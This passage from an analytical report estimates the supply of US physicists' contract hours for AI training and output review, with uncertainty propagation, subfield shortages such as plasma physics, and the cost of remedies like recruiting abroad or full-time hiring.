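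Sign-ups with a recruiting firm are a poor measure of participation. Foody puts Mercor's network at more than five million experts, but about 30,000 people work on the platform in a typical week, or 0.6% of the network. Some physicists are presumably waiting for a project. Mercor's *Physics Expert (PhD/Master's)* directs applicants to a listing that stays open whether or not the firm has matching work.

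### Adding retired and unemployed physicists

If 5% of the 5,800 retired physicists (290 people) worked 400 hours each, and buyers accepted 70% of those hours, they would add about 81,000 accepted hours. That is a third as many as the 1,700 employed participants supply.

The 5% is probably generous. If the earlier estimate for all fields applies to physics, only about 19% of retired physicists, or 1,100 people, still spend at least 50 hours a year on professional activities related to their doctorate. Recruiting 290 people from that group would require 26% of them to participate. If 10% participated, retired physicists would add about 31,000 hours.

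Unemployed physicists could matter as much despite their small number. If 20% of the 550 took part and each worked 1,000 hours, they would supply 77,000 accepted hours at the same y. The survey estimate of 550 has a standard error of 175, so two standard errors either side gives a range of 28,000 to 126,000 hours. The comparisons below leave out both groups until the section on remedies.

### How the errors combine

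The high case in the table is 250 times the low case. Either case would require every value to be wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely if the errors are independent.

Consider five factors that could each be half or double the best estimate. Stacking all the worst cases makes the product wrong by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. But when one factor is too high, another will often be too low, and the errors partly cancel. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and independent errors then combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If each factor is uncertain by a factor k, then:

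combined factor = exp(√((ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + … + (ln k₅)²))

When each k is 2, the square root is √5 × 0.693 = 1.55, and the combined factor is e^1.55 = 4.7. If each value has a 90% chance of lying between half and double its estimate, and the errors are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the product has about a 90% chance of lying within a factor of 4.7 of its estimate.

The same method works for the physics ranges. Here k is the square root of the high value divided by the low one.

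| Term | Range | k | Share of the combined uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active physicists who take part (p × w) | 1% to 16% | 4.0 | 70% |
| Paid hours each (h) | 100 to 500 | 2.2 | 24% |
| Share accepted (y) | 0.4 to 0.8 | 1.4 | 4% |
| Share still active (f) | 0.41 to 0.65 | 1.25 | 2% |

The shares come from the squared logarithms. The combined factor is 5.2, so the middle estimate of supply is 129,000 hours, with a range of about 25,000 to 680,000.

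An analyst with money for only one new survey should ask physicists whether they do this work or have turned it down. Knowing participation exactly would cut the combined factor from 5.2 to 2.5, while knowing both f and y exactly would only cut it to 5.0. Sampling error in the headcount hardly matters, since two standard errors are less than 3% of the total.

### When the errors are not independent

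If the errors tend to go in the same direction, they cancel less. In the example with five factors of 2, a correlation of 0.5 between every pair raises the combined factor from 4.7 to about 15. With perfect correlation it returns to 32.

A change in the job market could easily affect several terms at once. *Humans in the machine* (bianet, 2026) reports that laid-off and underemployed people already do some of this work. If more physicists lost their jobs or had their hours cut, more would want the work (a higher w) and they would have more time for it (a higher h). Pay also affects both terms, so an analyst who assumes too low a rate will probably underestimate them.

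A buyer's decision can cut the hours of many participants at once. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about contractors, describes a woman who joined a Mercor project with several hundred people. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. If a client also discards unfinished work from a cancelled project, both h and y fall.

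The link between willingness and hours can bias the estimate as well as widen its range. Suppose that among 1,000 physicists, 900 have a 2% chance of taking part and would sell 100 hours each, while the other 100 have a 50% chance and would sell 600 hours each. The average chance of taking part is 6.8% and the average physicist would sell 150 hours, so multiplying the averages gives 10,200 hours. The actual expected total is 31,800 hours, because 50 of the 68 expected participants would sell 600 hours each.

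The payroll estimates avoid this mistake by using the average hours of people who already take part. But using that average creates another mistake if the developer wants to expand. In the example, participants average 468 hours. If the developer doubled their number to 136 and all the newcomers came from the less willing group, total hours would rise by only 6,800, or 21%. A calculation with a constant h would predict a gain of 100%.

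### Supply compared with demand

If one large developer needs 5 million accepted hours of expert work a year for training, and physics takes 2% of the total, the developer needs 100,000 hours of physics work a year. The 5 million figure allows for some growth over the middle estimate based on spending, which was 3 million.

The 2% is a guess. Physics accounts for 4.7% of the doctorate holders in NCSES's survey, but developers also buy expertise in law, medicine, finance and other fields that the survey mostly leaves out. A developer that makes scientific research a priority could easily spend more than 2% on physics.

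| Supply estimate | Accepted hours | Share used by 100,000 hours of demand | Share used by 1 million hours of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7,100 | 1,410% | 14,100% |
| Middle | 129,000 | 77% | 770% |
| Round values | 241,000 | 41% | 410% |
| High | 1,779,000 | 6% | 56% |

With the round values, one developer would use about 40% of what physicists could supply, and ten times that demand would be about four times the supply. With the middle values, the developer would use more than three-quarters of the supply, leaving little for anyone else.

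If the factor of 5.2 around the middle estimate is treated as a 90% range, supply has about a 60% chance of covering 100,000 hours and about a 2% chance of covering 1 million. Both figures assume independent errors, so they are probably too extreme, especially the second.

Total demand could grow tenfold without any one developer growing tenfold, because all developers recruit from the same physicists. Five developers whose needs each doubled from 100,000 to 200,000 hours would together need 1 million. At the round values, there are enough hours for two developers that each need 100,000, but not for three, unless they buy some of the same tasks from a shared supplier.

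Buyers' requirements can also remove much of the supply. The *Physics PhD* posting with the 10-hour minimum requires a doctorate from a prestigious university, at least three years of experience and published research. Mercor's *Physics PhD Researchers* posting is open to people in only 12 countries and requires a graduate degree from a top university in North America or western Europe. If half of active physicists met a developer's rules (an invented share), the round estimate would fall to about 120,000 hours and still cover the 100,000, but the middle estimate would fall short at 65,000.

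### The values at which the answer changes

The next table shows how much w or h would have to change for supply to equal demand, with the other terms held constant. The middle case uses p = 0.60, the value calculated for physics.

| Term | Assumed value | Value needed for 100,000 hours | Value needed for 1 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| w, round values | 0.10 | 0.041 | 0.41 |
| h, round values | 200 | 83 | 830 |
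| w, middle values | 0.083 | 0.065 | 0.65 |
| h, middle values | 200 | 155 | 1,550 |

In the middle case, a fall in participation from 8.3% to under 6.5% of permitted physicists would turn a surplus into a shortage. That difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in w, so the middle estimate doesn't establish whether supply is large enough for even one developer. A fall in h reduces supply slightly more than the table implies because y falls too. If tests, training and meetings take 40 hours per participant, supply falls short once h drops below 164.

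The conclusion is much firmer for 1 million hours. Someone with a 54-hour job and a limit of 60 hours a week can sell 300 hours a year, or 580 with more work outside term, so neither 830 nor 1,550 hours is realistic for side work. A participation rate of 0.41 is twice the high value suggested earlier. Supply could reach 1 million hours only if several terms were well above their middle values at once.

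Reviewing models in use requires hours in addition to those spent on training. After one developer has used its 100,000 hours, 141,000 remain at the round values and 29,000 at the middle values. How many answers physicists could check in that time depends mostly on which answers count as physics.

OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reports that about 1.3 million users send ChatGPT nearly 8.4 million messages a week on advanced topics in science and mathematics. OpenAI counts a message as advanced if it is aimed at research and needs graduate-level knowledge to answer well. According to UNN, computer science, data science and AI lead this use, so physics probably has a modest share. If that share is 10% and each message gets one answer, ChatGPT gives about 44 million advanced physics answers a year.

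The table shows the highest review rate the remaining hours could support at 10 minutes per review. The second row uses the much broader assumption of a billion outputs a day across all subjects, 2% of them in physics.

| Outputs that could need review | Outputs a year | Highest review rate, round values | Highest review rate, middle values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced physics messages to ChatGPT | 44 million | 1 in 52 | 1 in 250 |
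| All physics-related outputs | 7.3 billion | 1 in 8,600 | 1 in 42,000 |

If each review took an hour, the rates for advanced messages would fall to 1 in 310 and 1 in 1,500. OpenAI's count of advanced messages rose by 47% during 2025, and another year of growth at that pace would also reduce the rates by about a third if expert hours stayed fixed.

Even so, randomly checking one advanced physics answer in a thousand appears feasible. At 10 minutes each, the checks would take about 7,300 hours a year. Checking every answer would take 7.3 million hours a year, 30 times the whole supply at the round values.

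Some checking will be part of physicists' main jobs and won't add to demand for side work. For example, OpenAI describes models that digest shift logs and alerts at large physics facilities, including US national laboratories. Staff physicists there would presumably check the results.

### Shortages within physics

Physics as a whole can have a surplus while one subfield has a shortage, because a specialist in magnets may be unable to judge a calculation about fusion plasma. NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate, citizenship status* gives the subfields of the 1,932 people who earned US physics doctorates in 2024.

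The table divides the 241,000 hours in the same proportions, assuming that older physicists have the same mix of subfields and are equally likely to take part. The demand figures are invented but add up to the same 100,000 hours as before.

| Subfield | Doctorates in 2024 | Participants | Accepted hours supplied | Hours demanded | Surplus or shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condensed matter and materials | 317 | 283 | 39,600 | 30,000 | +9,600 |
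| Elementary particles | 163 | 145 | 20,300 | 10,000 | +10,300 |
| Nuclear | 85 | 76 | 10,600 | 10,000 | +600 |
| Plasma and high temperature | 73 | 65 | 9,100 | 20,000 | −10,900 |
| All other physics | 1,294 | 1,153 | 161,500 | 30,000 | +131,500 |

Total supply is more than twice total demand, but the developer can get less than half the hours it wants from plasma physicists. Demand could plausibly be this concentrated. OpenAI has agreed to work with the US Department of Energy on AI for science, with fusion among the possible applications. A developer that trained a model for fusion research would need plasma physicists in particular.

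The degree categories understate the number of specialists in each subfield, because about 41% of the 2024 graduates are in general or leftover categories, and some of them must be plasma physicists. Distributing those graduates proportionally among the named subfields would raise the plasma supply to about 15,500 hours, still short of 20,000.

Experts can also work outside the exact subject of their thesis. In a separate posting, also titled *Physics PhD*, Mercor recruits in four broad groups, one of which combines string theory, quantum field theory, particle physics and nuclear physics. This grouping seems reasonable for textbook problems and makes shortages less likely. For a question at the edge of current research, even "plasma physics" may be too broad, since someone who studies the solar wind may know little about the plasma inside a fusion reactor.

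PYMNTS reports that recruiters were advertising $170 an hour for experts in condensed matter physics in October 2026, while the Mercor physics postings described here offer between $55 and $140. High pay can be a sign that specialists are scarce, but condensed matter is the largest named subfield, so the high rate probably reflects strong demand or unusually difficult tasks more than a small number of experts. This is also only one advertised rate, so it is weak evidence.

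Visa rules affect subfields differently, at least among recent graduates. In 2024, 42% of new physics doctorate holders had temporary visas, but the share was 55% in condensed matter and 22% in nuclear physics. Many of the recent condensed matter graduates a developer might want to hire can't legally take side work in the United States.

### Which remedies add the most hours

If demand reached 1 million hours, one or more developers would have to find 759,000 hours beyond the 241,000 calculated from the round values. The next table compares four ways to add hours, each on its own. The size of each change is an assumption, with a more cautious version beside it. Costs assume that specialists earn $100 an hour before any increase and that a recruiting firm passes on to them 65% of what the developer pays. For full-time staff, costs are based on the earlier invented figure of $260,000 a year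 in salary and benefits.

| Remedy | Assumption | Accepted hours added | Cautious assumption | Accepted hours added | Cost per added hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit abroad | twice as many active physicists as in the US, equally willing | 482,000 | a quarter of US hours | 60,000 | $220 |
| Hire full time | 1% of active US physicists | 316,000 | 0.5% | 158,000 | $177 |
| Double the pay | participation doubles | 241,000 | participation rises by 41% | 100,000 | $660 |
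| Recruit retired physicists | 5% of them, 400 hours each | 81,000 | 110 people, 400 hours each | 31,000 | $220 |

The costs apply to the main assumptions, under which recruiting abroad adds the most hours. Mercor's *Physics Expert (PhD)* already accepts residents of 49 countries, including India, Japan, Germany and the United States, at $65 to $85 an hour. But the size of the foreign pool is the least certain number in the table. Of the contractors Mercor hired in 2025, 20% lived outside the United States. The cautious value assumes that physics follows the same pattern, in which case foreign physicists would add only a quarter of the US hours. Requiring a Western degree would shrink the pool further, as would any security rules that keep the work within one country.

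Full-time hiring is the most dependable option because the developer chooses how many people to hire instead of relying on an uncertain participation rate. At 1,470 accepted hours each, 516 full-time physicists could fill the gap of 759,000 hours. That is 2.4% of active US physicists, and equal to more than a quarter of the number of physics doctorates awarded in 2024. Universities and laboratories would notice if that many people left at once.

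Doubling the pay is expensive because the 1,700 existing participants also get the higher rate. Under the cautious assumption that participation rises by only 41%, each added hour would cost about $970. The gain would be smaller if the newcomers worked fewer hours than existing participants.

A single developer could get more hours than the table implies by paying more than its rivals. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found on 4 December 2026 that the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. With differences this large, one firm could attract many physicists who already do such work elsewhere. This would add few hours to the total, because its competitors would lose most of the hours it gained.

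Retired physicists add the fewest hours, but they cost no more than other side workers, and recruiting them takes nobody away from research. Recruiting them first, and then both hiring abroad and hiring full-time workers, would bring the total to 1.12 million hours on the main assumptions, enough to meet the higher demand without raising pay. On the cautious assumptions, the same three remedies would give only 490,000 hours.

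The order changes for a shortage in one subfield. Paying all physicists more to get the missing 10,900 plasma hours would mostly buy hours that the developer doesn't need. Eight full-time plasma physicists could fill the gap. That is about 1% of the roughly 810 active in the United States, if the 2024 proportions hold.
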